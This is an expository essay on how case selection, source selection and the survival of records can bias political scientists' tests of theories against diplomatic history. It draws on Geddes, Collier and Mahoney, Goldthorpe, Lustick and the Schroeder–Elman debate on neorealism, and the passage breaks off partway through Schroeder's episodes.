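# Selection bias in political scientists' use of diplomatic history

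## How selection can distort conclusions drawn from history

Diplomatic history is the study of negotiations, alliances, crises and wars between states. Historians write most of it, and political scientists who study international relations are among its heaviest users. They cannot run experiments to find out what causes wars, so they have to test theories of war, alliance and deterrence against past events.

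Diplomatic history reaches political scientists after several rounds of selection. Officials decided what to write down, archivists kept some papers and lost others, and historians chose which events to write about and which documents to quote. Political scientists then choose among the events and the books. Selection bias is the error that arises when choices like these are related to the conclusion drawn from the evidence. It can make a theory look better supported than it is, even if nobody lies or makes an arithmetic mistake.

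### Two uses of the past

Historians who write about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 usually want to explain the crisis itself, while political scientists more often want to explain something more general of which it is one example. In *Case Studies*, Jack Levy (2008) writes that political scientists ask "what is this a case of?" The missile crisis is a case of coercive diplomacy (getting one's way by threats) and of crisis management, among other things, and researchers would compare it with different events depending on which of these they were studying. Levy calls explaining one episode for its own sake idiographic and trying to generalise beyond it nomothetic. He considers most history idiographic and most social science nomothetic.

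Political science and history reward different kinds of work. According to *The Role of History in International Relations* (Elman and Elman 2008), political scientists value theories that are new, general and rely on few causes. They tend to treat an episode as interchangeable with others that share its features, and they divide the history into case-study chapters between a theoretical introduction and a conclusion. Historians keep their causal claims inside the narrative and do not expect the explanation of one war to fit the next. Elman and Elman stress that these are tendencies, and some books in each field could be mistaken for work in the other. Still, the difference can be jarring. In *Theories of International Relations*, a chapter for diplomatic historians, Robert Jervis recalls that Dean Acheson, a former American secretary of state, was bemused to learn that scholars treated him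 as an "independent variable", meaning a cause whose effects they wanted to measure.

Neorealism, the theory Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979, holds that the absence of a government above states shapes how they behave, whatever their leaders or constitutions are like. Neorealists expect states to balance, which means arming or allying against a state that is becoming dominant or threatening. They expect even states that dislike each other to combine to stop any one of them from dominating. To test a general claim like this, a scholar needs evidence on many states over a long period, far more than one person can study in the archives.

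A primary source is a record made by participants or witnesses, such as a dispatch, a diary or a cabinet minute. A secondary source is a later account, usually by a historian, based on primary sources. The historiography of a subject is the body of historians' writing on it, including its schools and disagreements. Political scientists rely on secondary sources for most general tests in international relations, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Levy quotes, thought that insisting on new primary research for every study would be disastrous because it would rule out most comparative history.

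Borrowing usually involves coding, or turning a narrative of events into categories or numbers that a researcher can compare or count. For example, "France allied with Russia in the 1890s because it feared Germany" becomes a 1 in a column headed "balancing". Researchers can make many mistakes in this step. In *Turning History into Data*, a guide for researchers who work with historical records, Cirone and Spirling recount how the writer Naomi Wolf counted the words "death recorded" in Victorian court records as executions. In the legal language of the time, the words meant that the judge had declined to pass a death sentence.

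Selection problems, which are separate from miscoding, can arise at two points. Case selection is the choice of which events, states or periods to study. Source selection is the choice of which historians' accounts or documents to rely on for a given event. A scholar can do one well and the other badly, for example by compiling a sound list of wars but relying on a slanted book for each, or by reading widely and fairly about an unrepresentative list.

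### Choosing the cases

In an invented example, 160 of 200 pairs of rival states have arms races and 40 do not. War follows in 10% of the rivalries in each group, so arms races make no difference to the chance of war. There are 16 wars after arms races and 4 without them.

Suppose that 20 of 200 rivalries ended in war, and that an arms race took place in 16 of those 20 and in 144 of the 180 that stayed peaceful. Both shares are 80%, so rivalries with arms races were no more likely to end in war than those without. A scholar who studied only the 20 wars would see that an arms race came before 80% of them and might mistake arms races for a powerful cause of war.

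Reading more about the 20 wars would not expose the mistake. A second hypothetical world shows why. It also has 200 rivalries and 20 wars, but only 100 of the rivalries involve an arms race. War follows in 16 of those and in 4 of the other 100, so here an arms race quadruples the risk.

| | Rivalries with an arms race | Wars among them | Rivalries without one | Wars among them | Share of wars with an arms race first |
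|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms races have no effect | 160 | 16 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 80% |
| Arms races quadruple the risk | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 4 (4%) | 80% |

The 20 wars show the same pattern of arms races in both worlds. The worlds differ only in the rivalries that ended peacefully, which the scholar left out. This is called selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because the result to be explained, such as war, occurred in them. Political scientists usually call it "selecting on the dependent variable". Jervis likewise argues that to explain why some crises lead to war, one has to look at those that did not. Critics of the case-study literature on deterrence have complained of much the same gap.

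A list of wars is the right sample for testing a claim that something is a necessary condition for war. If a theory says that war never happens without an arms race, only a war with no arms race before it can refute the theory. The four such wars in the example refute it in either world. Levy explicitly makes this exception, but he also observes that social scientists have few interesting claims of this strict form about large sets of cases, while such claims are common in explanations of single events.

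Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) became a real-world test of how much the choice of cases matters. Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In outline, Skocpol argued that foreign military pressure drives officials to attempt reforms, an upper class with its own wealth and a share of power resists them, the elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages take the chance to rebel. Skocpol used contrasting countries, including Prussia and Japan, to check some links in this chain, but none to check the link between foreign threat and revolutionary crisis.

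In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes tested Skocpol's argument about foreign threats and revolution on nine Spanish-American countries that had roughly the upper class and villages the argument requires. To avoid disputes over what counts as a severe threat, she counted only lost wars accompanied by invasion or loss of territory, and she allowed about twenty years for a revolution to follow. Of the eight defeats that met this standard, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat, but Geddes puts little weight on these two cases because Skocpol might have counted a threat short of a lost war as sufficient. She argues that a standard loose enough to include them would also add dozens of years in which a country was under threat and no revolution occurred.

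Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, are not convinced that the seven failures out of eight in Geddes's re-test are decisive. They point out that Skocpol had confined the argument to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states without a colonial past, and had expressly set aside Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. If revolutions have different causes in former colonies, the new cases bear on a different question and do not reveal selection bias in the old study. Geddes did not argue that the restriction was a bad one, and without that argument the re-test cannot refute the account of France, Russia and China. It is stronger evidence against Skocpol's broader remark, which Geddes quotes, that defeats and foreign threats contributed to "virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises".

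The disagreement is about how wide a comparison should be, and no formula settles that. Widening a narrow sample can reduce selection bias, but it may also mix events that work in different ways. Collier and Mahoney think it unrealistic to ask scholars who study a few cases closely to compare across settings where the causes plausibly differ, even if avoiding such comparisons introduces some bias. That seems reasonable so long as the scholar states the limits of the comparison in advance and keeps to them. Limits are much less convincing when the scholar adds them only after finding an awkward case.

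### When the outcome comes in degrees

War either breaks out or does not, but other outcomes, such as the number of dead or how far a crisis escalates, vary by degree. A scholar who studies only the severe cases still has differences among them to explain. The usual error is then the opposite one, of underestimating a real cause.

Statisticians call this kind of cut-off truncation. Collier and Mahoney illustrate it with a scatter of cases in which an outcome Y, on a scale up to 200, rises with a cause X. The line through all the cases is Y = 15.5 + 0.77X, so each extra point of X goes with about three quarters of a point more of Y. When they remove every case with a Y below 120 and fit the line again, the slope drops to 0.18.

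It helps to ask what a case needs in order to stay in the sample. At X = 60 the original line gives a Y of about 62, so a case there clears the bar only if other causes push it up by another 58 points. At X = 140 the line already gives 123, and a case can have slightly worse luck than average and still get in. The cases that remain at the low end of X are therefore the freakish ones, which something else lifted a long way. They raise the left-hand end of the line and flatten it. Write Y = a + bX + u, where u stands for everything other than X that moves the outcome, and let c be the cut-off. Among the cases that survive, the average outcome at a given X is

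E[Y | X, Y ≥ c] = a + bX + E[u | u ≥ c − a − bX]

where E means "the average of" and the upright bar means "among cases where". When b is positive, a higher X lowers the bar that u has to clear, so the last term shrinks as X grows. It eats into the rise that bX would produce by itself.

Excluding cases with high values of the outcome biases the estimate in the same way as excluding cases with low values. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, consider the effect of schooling on income in a sample that leaves out everyone above $15,000, and the estimate is again too low. They also explain that selection on the outcome shrinks the slope towards zero when there is a single cause, but that with several causes in the model the bias can in general go either way. Selecting cases by the cause is much safer. If a scholar keeps only the cases with a high value of the cause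 (X), the outcome (Y) can still take any value, and the expected slope does not change as long as the true relationship is a straight line.

Selecting cases by their outcome can therefore make an irrelevant factor look like a cause or hide a real cause. Geddes treats both errors as results of the same bad practice and thinks the first is at least as common as the second in work without statistics. Collier and Mahoney prefer to distinguish the two, because a study with no variation in its outcome has no regression slope for selection to flatten. They call this the "no-variance" problem and do not think it invalidates a study outright, since close study of one or two wars can be the best way to find an explanation worth testing. Geddes takes a similar view of how such studies can help find explanations.

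They also warn of a risk in detailed narrative. A scholar who digs deeply into extreme cases will tend to find whatever made them extreme, the large u in the formula. Those findings may be sound, but the scholar errs by offering them as the explanation of ordinary cases too.

Political scientists often trace a decision step by step within a single event. This method, called process tracing, is the part of their work that most resembles a historian's. Collier and Mahoney say that it cannot remove selection bias, because knowing unusual cases better does not make them typical. Levy reports that other specialists in the method think this criticism does not apply, since tracing one event involves no comparison between events. In practice, the two views mostly concern different claims. Good documents might establish that fear of a rival's new battleships pushed a particular cabinet into a particular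 war, but not how often such fear leads to war.

### Choosing the sources

Suppose now that the list of events is beyond reproach, and that for each event there are three historians' accounts. Each account favours the theory with probability 0.4, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented too.) A theorist who draws one account per event at random will find support in 40% of events, which is a poor showing. A theorist who is free to choose comes away empty-handed only when all three accounts are unfavourable. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so a favourable account exists for

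1 − 0.6³ = 78%

of events. The events are the same and so are the historians. Only the freedom to choose has changed, and it has nearly doubled the apparent success of the theory.

The effect compounds over a book's case studies. With five cases, a theorist who chooses which accounts to cite has about a 30% chance of being able to support the theory in every chapter, compared with 1% for one who draws accounts at random. The effect also grows with the size of the literature. If an event had ten independent accounts, a theorist who chooses among them would find a supportive one 99.4% of the time, so the most famous and most written-about events are the easiest to fit to a theory.

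All of this can happen without bad faith. Because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence that fits what one already expects, a reader can sincerely find the account they prefer the most persuasive of the three. Cirone and Spirling think such selection is often unconscious. They add that library catalogues and search engines now make it worse by recommending works similar to the one a reader has just looked up. The political scientist Ian Lustick had warned the discipline about the general problem in 1996.

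The 78% figure assumes that the historians work independently, but historians read each other. If two of the three follow the third, there is really only one account, and the picker's chance of finding one that favours the theory falls back to 40%. If one copies another and the third works alone, there are two accounts, and the chance is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Copying therefore leaves the picker less to choose from, but it also makes the historians appear to have reached the same view independently. Three independent historians would all favour the theory in only 6.4% of events, so their agreement should impress readers. If two copy the third, all three will favour it in 40% of events, and a footnote citing all of them provides no more evidence than a footnote citing one.

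Historians' accounts can also depend on each other in the opposite way, because historians build reputations by overturning the last major book. If each new account tends to disagree with its predecessor, the chance that at least one of the three suits the theorist rises above 78%. Controversy is healthy for historians, but it also makes it easier for a theorist to find a supporting citation.

### Selection before any scholar arrives

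Even a scholar who read every account of every event would face selection in the events themselves. Jervis distinguishes this from selection by the researcher, using the example of peacekeeping. If civil wars seldom restart in countries where peacekeepers have gone, that does not prove that peacekeepers work, because governments may send them to the easier conflicts.

Selection also occurs when some states survive and others do not. Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation so useful that every state that failed to adopt it was defeated and absorbed by a neighbour. A researcher who draws a random sample of eighteenth-century states will find the innovation in all of them, and so cannot see that it mattered. This is survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only what lasted or left records. Random sampling does not prevent it, because the sample is drawn only from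 the survivors.

Paper records also survive unevenly. Some are lost by accident, as when fire burned the 1890 American census, and damp and bookworms have destroyed many others. An accident unrelated to the research subject reduces the evidence but does not bias what remains. Cirone and Spirling warn that researchers should argue that a loss was unrelated to their subject, not assume it. This warning is especially relevant to students of war, because fighting can destroy the records they need. Ireland's Public Record Office was destroyed in 1922, the year the country's civil war began, and looting or destruction has hit archives and libraries in Iraq and in Bosnia and Herzegovina this century.

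Weak governments keep fewer written records. Researchers studying the sale of public offices in eighteenth-century Mexico gathered records from 102 districts and found that Mexico City and the larger districts were over-represented, for unknown reasons. Record keepers left out some things because everyone took them for granted, and some people because they considered them unimportant. A gap may also mean that there was nothing to record, and the two kinds of gap look alike to later researchers. Gaps in diplomatic records are probably a particular problem, because a threat so effective that nobody ever tested it is likely to leave fewer documents than a crisis that ambassadors wrote about at length.

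Some surviving records are easier to reach than others. Convenience sampling, the use of whatever evidence is easiest to obtain, now favours material that libraries have scanned. Cirone and Spirling compare it to the drunkard's search, in which a drunk man looks for his keys under the lamp-post because the light is better there, but they add that historical researchers often do not realise they are searching this way.

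Some of the easiest documents to find are ones that somebody wanted found. In 1782 Benjamin Franklin, then an American diplomat in Paris, printed a fake supplement to a Boston newspaper, complete with advertisements, hoping that European editors would reprint its invented atrocities and turn opinion against Britain. Some editors did reprint them. Governments have tried to shape opinion on a larger scale. After the First World War, both the defeated and the victorious powers published long series of their diplomatic papers, and scholars of the war's origins came to depend on them. According to the publisher Berghahn Books, the essays in Keith Wilson's edited volume *Forging the Collective Memory* show that governments used those series to promote a more palatable story of how the war began.

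## Choosing among historians: Ian Lustick's argument

Governments that published slanted collections of their own papers influenced the historians who used them, and through those historians, the political scientists who read nothing else on the subject. Political scientists discussing their field's reliance on historians usually cite Ian Lustick's *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996). Lustick, of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that scholars who test theories on historians' accounts can unintentionally slant the result by their choice of historians. The argument had started among sociologists five years earlier.

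### Goldthorpe's attack

John Goldthorpe, a British sociologist who had trained as a historian, set out the complaint in *The uses of history in sociology* (1991). He mainly criticized what he called grand historical sociology, books that cover whole societies over centuries and take their evidence from histories written by others. The leading example was Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), which traced three routes by which countries became modern.

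As a student, Goldthorpe had learned to define a historical fact as an inference from the relics, meaning the physical remains of the past, chiefly documents. These relics are limited and probably unrepresentative of what once existed. Two historians can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same relics, and they may never settle the disagreement because the document that would settle it is gone. The Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer had compared works of history to heaps of stones and bricks from which sociology would build. Goldthorpe thought modern authors still used histories this way, even though historians' conclusions are much less solid than Spencer's comparison implies.

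Goldthorpe tested the charge by following Moore's footnotes. Moore had written that there was "little reason to question" that commercially minded landowners, and to a lesser extent yeomen (small independent farmers), were among the main opponents of the king and so an important cause of the English Civil War. Moore relied chiefly on two works by R. H. Tawney on the gentry and the land, and on Mildred Campbell's book on the yeomen. None of the three is directly about the Civil War, and Goldthorpe found remarkably little in them to support the link Moore needed between how people made their money and which side they took.

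Moore had also taken a side in a dispute among historians. By the 1960s many English historians were giving up the view associated with Tawney. Some gave the leading role to other groups, and others doubted that economic position had much to do with allegiance. After a study of the members of the Long Parliament, which fought Charles I, Tawney himself acknowledged that their split into royalists and parliamentarians had little connection with economic interest or class. Moore reworked that study's figures in an appendix to save the thesis. Goldthorpe thought Moore only committed the ecological fallacy, inferring how individuals behaved from averages for their groups.

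According to Goldthorpe, Moore preferred Tawney because Moore's theory required England to have had a successful bourgeois revolution, in which a rising commercial class breaks the old order. Moore praised the books that suited him as "excellent analysis" and disparaged others as "conservative historiography", without making a serious case for the choice. Wide reading is not much protection against this if the reader has already settled on a conclusion. Another sociologist, Immanuel Wallerstein, read more widely about the same war and still arrived at the conclusion his theory required. Goldthorpe reckons that at least as many of the authorities Wallerstein cited would reject that conclusion as accept it.

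Goldthorpe infers Moore's motive from how Moore cites his sources. A more innocent possibility is that Moore read Tawney early and built part of his theory on Tawney's account. Even then, the English case would not test the theory, because Moore would have checked it against the same account he drew it from.

Theda Skocpol had defended the use of secondary sources by comparing it to reanalysing an old survey. Goldthorpe replied that reanalysing a survey means going back to the original answers, while reading a monograph gives only the historian's interpretation of the evidence. He put more weight on Skocpol's concession that comparative scholars had not yet agreed on rules for using historians' books. Until they did, he wrote, they would enjoy "a delightful freedom to play 'pick-and-mix' in history's sweetshop".

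### The replies of 1994

The *British Journal of Sociology* printed several replies three years later. Nicky Hart criticized the contrast Goldthorpe had drawn between historians, who must rely on relics, and sociologists, who can generate new evidence by asking people questions. As Williams, Williams and Williams (1998) report in *Sociology and Historical Explanation*, Hart argued that all data have the quality of relics and start to "fossilize" even while researchers are collecting them. Stephen Mennell, a former pupil of Goldthorpe's, makes the same point in *History is Not Bunk* (2017), noting that Goldthorpe's own survey data on social mobility, gathered in the 1970s, have become relics too. They are right, but a survey designer can at least decide whom to ask and what to ask them, while nobody can now survey the gentry of 1642. Hart's point also doesn't help a reader decide between Tawney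 and his critics.

Defending the purpose of grand historical sociology, Michael Mann called sociology the science of society "regardless of tense" and cheerfully accepted that large comparisons take little interest in the particularities of history. An introduction to a later interview, Mann and Angeletti's *Les pouvoirs de l'État* (2015), quotes his list of problems that called for more such work, including the collapse of communism, the revival of German power and the return of nationalism. These are good reasons to attempt large comparisons, but they don't explain how to do them well. Williams and colleagues are not surprised that so much grand historical sociology is bad history, given this lack of interest in particulars. They also reject sending every sociologist to the archives as a cure, since historians build on one another's findings too.

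Nicos Mouzelis, whose own work on the Balkans and Latin America owed much to Moore, answered Goldthorpe's complaints about evidence. If Moore's evidence on the Civil War was shaky, he argued, historians and sociologists should point this out, and the debate would lead someone to repair or drop the hypothesis. Theorists do not have to pick the convenient account. A detached scholar can admit that the surviving evidence does not settle a question and adjust the theory accordingly. Historians who write on the largest scale, such as Fernand Braudel, also depend on other historians' work, and Mouzelis asked whether Goldthorpe wanted them to stop too. He added that large comparisons suggest new hypotheses, and that researchers sometimes return to the archives because of them and find new relics.

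Mouzelis also tried to turn Goldthorpe's argument against him by asking how he knew, if not from secondary sources, that Tawney's thesis was losing ground. This objection only partly works. The claim that historians were abandoning a thesis is about historians, and their books are the primary sources for it. In a note, however, Goldthorpe also judges that the newer historians had succeeded in undermining the evidence for a bourgeois revolution. That is a claim about the seventeenth century, and Mouzelis could fairly ask what evidence Goldthorpe had for it.

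The appeal to detachment is the weak part of Mouzelis's case, since people subject to confirmation bias generally believe they are detached. He is right that debate corrects errors, but it does so after publication, and only if someone who knows about the historians' dispute happens to read the theorist's book.

### How the choice of historian decides the test

Lustick brought the complaint to political science and made it more precise. Political scientists who used history as a laboratory built a background narrative from historians' books and then coded it, but they gave almost no thought to how they chose the books. For most periods and subjects, several accounts are available, and they differ in more than detail because historians bring their own ideas, often unstated, about what matters and what counts as a sensible explanation. Those ideas affect which events historians include and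 how they connect them.

A theorist who thinks in terms of class will find a history organised around class clearer and more convincing than one organised around religion. It will also be easier to code, because the categories are already there. If the theorist then uses that history to test the theory, the events are likely to fit, because a historian with similar ideas arranged them.

This is worse than random error in a scholar's sources. Some random errors would favour the theory and others would count against it, so studying more cases would help. Preferring one kind of historian skews every case in the same direction. Ten cases coded from like-minded historians can therefore look like strong confirmation even though they all share the same fault.

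Historians' vocabulary alone can create a pattern. The political scientist Jørgen Møller gives an example in *The Problem of History Revisited*, a post on the Broadstreet blog. Historians once described ancient China as feudal in a sense very close to the European one. Later historians decided that it had not been feudal, and some then proposed dropping the word for Europe as well. Anyone who had used the older books to code both places as feudal would have found a parallel that owed much to the historians' choice of label.

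Historians' accounts clearly differ, but whether every account carries a theory that colours its findings is more open to dispute. *Values, Objectivity, and Explanation in Historiography* examines a quarrel over Danish Cold War history that drew in political parties, newspapers and the courts, and concludes that historians can nevertheless produce accounts that deserve to be called objective. Lustick's argument can hold even if this is right, because two scrupulous historians may answer different questions about one event, and a theorist can still pick the one whose question is more convenient. The claim that theorists are drawn to congenial accounts is about psychology. Moore is a vivid example, but one famous case cannot show how common the habit is.

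Lustick thought political scientists could still use secondary sources responsibly if they directly examined patterns in what historians have written, instead of treating the books as "History" itself. Mouzelis had inadvertently drawn the same distinction when he asked how Goldthorpe knew that Tawney was going out of fashion.

### From domestic politics to diplomacy

Most of the history behind Lustick's article is domestic. He cites Moore, the works by Tawney and Campbell that Moore had used, and several books and articles on the Liberal prime minister William Gladstone and Ireland. Lustick had written on Ireland himself, in a comparison of how Britain, France and Israel dealt with territories they might absorb or give up. MERIP's review, *Ian Lustick, Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1995), explains one of the comparison's central concepts, the "regime threshold". A government that wants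 to leave a territory reaches this threshold when it worries more about violent disorder and challenges to the state's authority than about defections from its own party or coalition.

The choice of historian can affect how a scholar applies a concept like that. Suppose a scholar wants to know which side of the threshold Britain was on in 1886. A history of party manoeuvres in London will cover defections more fully than disorder, and a history of unrest in Ireland will do the reverse. Even if both are accurate, a scholar who read only one could easily place Britain on the wrong side.

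Diplomacy raises the same difficulty because so much of the coding concerns motive. Documents usually establish when a government signed an alliance, but they are less clear about whether ministers signed it out of fear of a neighbour, hope of colonial gains or a need for a success to show voters. A historian has to decide which motive to emphasise. Neorealists expect fear of a rival to matter most, so they will prefer historians who emphasise it, while scholars who think foreign policy grows out of domestic politics will prefer others.

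Diplomatic historians also leave much to the coder's judgment. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign affairs, they treat causation informally, some because they think causal inference is a matter for statisticians. If a historian never says which of four causes mattered most, the political scientist coding the case has to decide.

In one respect, selection bias is easier to guard against in diplomatic history than in domestic political history. A negotiation leaves papers in at least two capitals, and historians in each country write about it. Scholars can compare the two countries' accounts, a check that may not be available for a purely internal dispute, but many read only the side whose language they know.

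### Four strategies and one decision

Lustick proposed four strategies for working with rival accounts: being true to one school, explaining variance in the historiography, quasi-triangulation, and explicit triage. Gladstone's turn to Irish Home Rule is a good test case for them because historians agree about much of what happened but disagree about why.

Home Rule meant a parliament in Dublin for Irish affairs, within the United Kingdom. At the general election of late 1885, the Liberals won 335 seats, the Conservatives 249 and the Irish nationalists 86, which equalled the gap between the two larger parties. In December the press learned that Gladstone favoured Home Rule. He returned to office early in 1886 and introduced a Home Rule bill. The bill split the Liberals, and the House of Commons rejected it in June.

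In 1938, J. L. Hammond presented Gladstone as a statesman with a moral commitment to Ireland. A. B. Cooke and John Vincent, in *The Governing Passion* (1974), described rivalry and calculation among politicians at Westminster. Dunne (1987), in *Responses to Gladstonian home rule and land reform*, contrasts Hammond's "romantic" Gladstone with Cooke and Vincent's account of party intrigue. Roberts (2014), in *Gladstone and the Irish Question*, writes that the work of H. C. G. Matthew, who edited Gladstone's diaries, casts doubt on the idea that Gladstone had a special mission to Ireland. In the later 1870s Gladstone believed that he had dealt with the main Irish grievances, and he told Liberals in Birmingham that the remaining inconveniences would pass away.

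A scholar might want to test the theory that leaders loosen their hold on a territory when doing so helps them against rivals at home. The scholar would code Gladstone's case as 1 if party advantage was his main reason for supporting Irish Home Rule, and 0 if it was not.

A scholar who follows the strategy of being true to one school names a group of like-minded historians, gives reasons for trusting them and keeps to them. With Cooke and Vincent the entry for 1886 is 1, and with Hammond it is 0. The finding is conditional on the chosen historians being right about how politicians behave, and readers who know this can judge the condition for themselves. But Cooke and Vincent's approach takes for granted much of what the theory asserts, so their support is weak evidence for it. The scholar would learn more by adopting Hammond's school, because evidence of party calculation would be more convincing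 from a historian who admired Gladstone's principles. The strategy is also hard to use across countries. To compare Ireland with Algeria, the scholar would need a matching school among historians of France, which may not exist.

Explaining variance in the historiography means asking why historians disagree, in this case why Hammond finds principle where Cooke and Vincent find intrigue. They wrote nearly forty years apart and, more importantly, looked at different things. Someone who reads mainly what politicians wrote to one another about tactics will find more tactics than someone who follows Gladstone's thinking about Ireland over decades. The two accounts may even be compatible, with conviction explaining why Gladstone came to favour Home Rule and party politics explaining why he acted that winter. If so, the scholar should split the column in two, one for the policy's direction and one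 for its timing, and code the theory 1 only for timing.

That is probably the most interesting of the four results, and the one that takes the most work, because the scholar has to study the historians' own history and may end up knowing more about them than about Gladstone. But showing that Hammond's liberal sympathies led him to admire Gladstone does not show that Hammond was wrong. A theorist can also easily explain away the historians who disagree with the theory and forget to do the same to those who agree.

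In quasi-triangulation, the scholar keeps the claims on which historians of different outlooks agree. The term comes from surveying, where triangulation means fixing a point by sighting it from two known positions. Cooke and Vincent have no reason to support Hammond's account, so a reader can be more confident in the claims they share with him. For 1886, the accounts agree on the election figures, the split in the party and the fate of the bill. They don't agree on Gladstone's main motive, so the scholar has to leave that cell blank.

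When historians disagree, leaving a value blank is better than coding it as 1 because that is convenient. But theories usually depend on the points that historians dispute, so a scholar who leaves every disputed value blank may have little left to test. Blanks can also turn a problem of source selection into one of case selection. If the scholar drops every event whose cause historians dispute, the remaining events are those with an obvious cause, and perhaps those that few historians have debated.

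Agreement among historians can also mislead when they have all overlooked the same thing. A political journal kept in Dublin in the mid-1880s shows that important officials at Dublin Castle, the seat of British administration in Ireland, favoured Home Rule, a fact that historical accounts have too often ignored. A scholar who compared several of those accounts would have found no disagreement about the officials because the accounts left them out.

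In explicit triage, the scholar tells the reader which accounts are available, which one the study relies on at each disputed point, and why. For 1886 the scholar might prefer Matthew, who knew the diaries closely, and cite Gladstone's confidence in the 1870s as a reason to reject the idea of a lifelong mission. That would not prove that Gladstone acted for party advantage. He could have changed his mind late and sincerely, and the nationalists had just won more than four-fifths of Ireland's seats, which was a respectable reason to think again. A careful scholar might therefore enter 0 and note that the case for party advantage is unproven. Another could accept everything Matthew found and still enter 1.

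In triage, the scholar is free to choose among historians but states the reasons, so other people can see the choice. But a clever author can nearly always find respectable reasons for a preference formed on other grounds. Moore gave reasons of a sort when he praised some books and called others conservative. Readers should ask whether the author would have accepted the same historian for the stated reason if the historian's conclusion had been unwelcome.

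Of the four strategies, triage requires the least work and should probably be the minimum. It also works well with quasi-triangulation: an author can enter agreed facts directly and discuss disputed ones in a note. Few authors do even this much. In a Broadstreet post, Møller observes that scholars often cite Lustick, but mostly just to acknowledge the problem, and that an otherwise excellent textbook on comparative history mentions it only in passing. He admits to similar faults in his own earlier work and suspects that incentives are to blame, since editors and reviewers reward a clear story over a tentative one. In *The Problem of History* (2022), he asks political scientists to be more self-conscious and critical when using historians' work, and to make this clear when they present research. He has also drawn up more specific rules with Svend-Erik Skaaning, and Cameron Thies has written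 a practical guide to choosing sources.

### Are ten historians ten observations?

Lustick claimed that studying patterns among historians can also help produce historical studies with more observations than variables. Comparative work is chronically short of observations. With three cases, a constant and two causes will normally fit the outcomes perfectly, whichever two causes the scholar chooses, so the fit is not evidence for those causes. If each historian's account counted as an observation, three cases with eight accounts each would supply 24.

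Whether each book counts as a separate observation depends on the research question. If the question is why historians disagree, each book is an observation, and the scholar can ask whether conclusions vary with the author's nationality, generation or archive. If the question is why governments give up territory, the 24 accounts describe only three governments. Using several accounts of the same government can make the description of it more reliable, but it doesn't add more governments to compare.

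Pooling the accounts could create a false result. Historians who believe that violence in Ireland moved Gladstone will write more about the violence than those who think he was outmanoeuvring colleagues. "Severe violence" and "concession out of fear" would then be strongly correlated across the eight accounts. That correlation would come from how historians construct explanations, since all eight accounts describe the same man and the same level of violence.

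Several accounts can still improve the measurement of a single case, provided their errors are to some extent independent. Suppose each account places a cause on a numerical scale, and split its error into a part *s* that all the historians share and a part *u* peculiar to each. Averaging *m* accounts shrinks only the second part:

variance of the average = Var(*s*) + Var(*u*)/*m*

Let *r* be the share of one account's error variance that comes from *s*. The average is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent accounts:

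*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If historians share half of the error variance (*r* = 0.5), twelve accounts are worth 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Twenty-four are worth about 1.9, and no number of accounts can be worth more than two. If historians share only a tenth (*r* = 0.1), twelve accounts are worth nearly six. So it matters more to find historians who are likely to be wrong for different reasons than to find more historians. These values of *r* are invented, and in practice nobody knows the real one.

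There are good reasons to think it is often large. Historians of one decision use many of the same papers, so a lost or doctored file misleads all of them. They learn from the same teachers and respond to the same famous books. Some also share political commitments. Kimmerling (1995), in *Academic History Caught in the Cross-Fire*, describes most academic historians and social scientists in Israel at the time as proudly committed to Zionism in their writing, though they also tried to maintain high scholarly standards. If he is right, ten careful books by these scholars on the origins of an Arab–Israeli war would involve a lot of separate archival research, but the outlooks behind them would be less independent. Historians in other countries may well share national convictions too.

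All historians also know what happened next. In *Bound to Happen* (2019), Mukharji and Zeckhauser argue that hindsight leads people, including professional historians, to underestimate how uncertain the past was and to imply more certainty about causes than the evidence justifies. They call this explanation bias. Comparing British with Irish historians, or older with younger ones, will not remove an error that all of them make in the same direction. The bias makes every cause look a little more decisive than it was, whichever school of historians a political scientist relies on.

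Rival accounts are more useful for showing how far a result depends on disputed judgements. If each of three cases has two defensible codings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the data. A scholar can run the test on all eight and report how many support the theory. This prevents the scholar from presenting one favourable version as though it were the only one. The eight versions still cover only three cases, however, and the test cannot detect a mistake that all the historians share.

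## Choosing episodes: Paul Schroeder and balancing in Europe, 1648–1945

Lustick's strategies are meant for political scientists who have to rely on historians' work. In 1994 Paul Schroeder, a historian at the University of Illinois, compared neorealism with some 300 years of European diplomacy himself and reported, in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, that the two did not fit. He advised historians not to adopt neorealism and political scientists not to assume that the past supported it. He had issued a working paper on the subject, *The neo-realist theory of international politics*, in 1991.

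Schroeder mainly challenged the idea that states balance against power. In a passage that Randall Schweller quotes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Waltz wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure", because a state or coalition that gathers too much power provokes others to oppose it. Schroeder found that states facing a dominant or dangerous neighbour often did something else. Some hid, by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet in the hope that the trouble would pass. Others tried to transcend the conflict by settling it through law or general agreement, so that nobody had to take sides. Many bandwagoned, joining the stronger or more threatening side for protection or a share of the winnings.

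Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, then doctoral candidates at Columbia University, objected in a long letter to *International Security*, which had published the article. The journal printed their letter with a short reply from Schroeder as *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995). The Elmans argued that most of Schroeder's episodes, correctly classified, were evidence for neorealism, though they hardly questioned his facts.

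### Three episodes, each read twice

In 1785 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II tried to acquire Bavaria in exchange for the Austrian Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium. The plan alarmed the other princes of the German Empire, and Frederick II of Prussia organised a league against it. Prussia's part looks like ordinary balancing. But the Empire's many small states could not, in Schroeder's words, hope "to stop Prussia or Austria by force". Some appealed to law and tried to form a union of their own. Schroeder treated such responses as alternatives to balancing.

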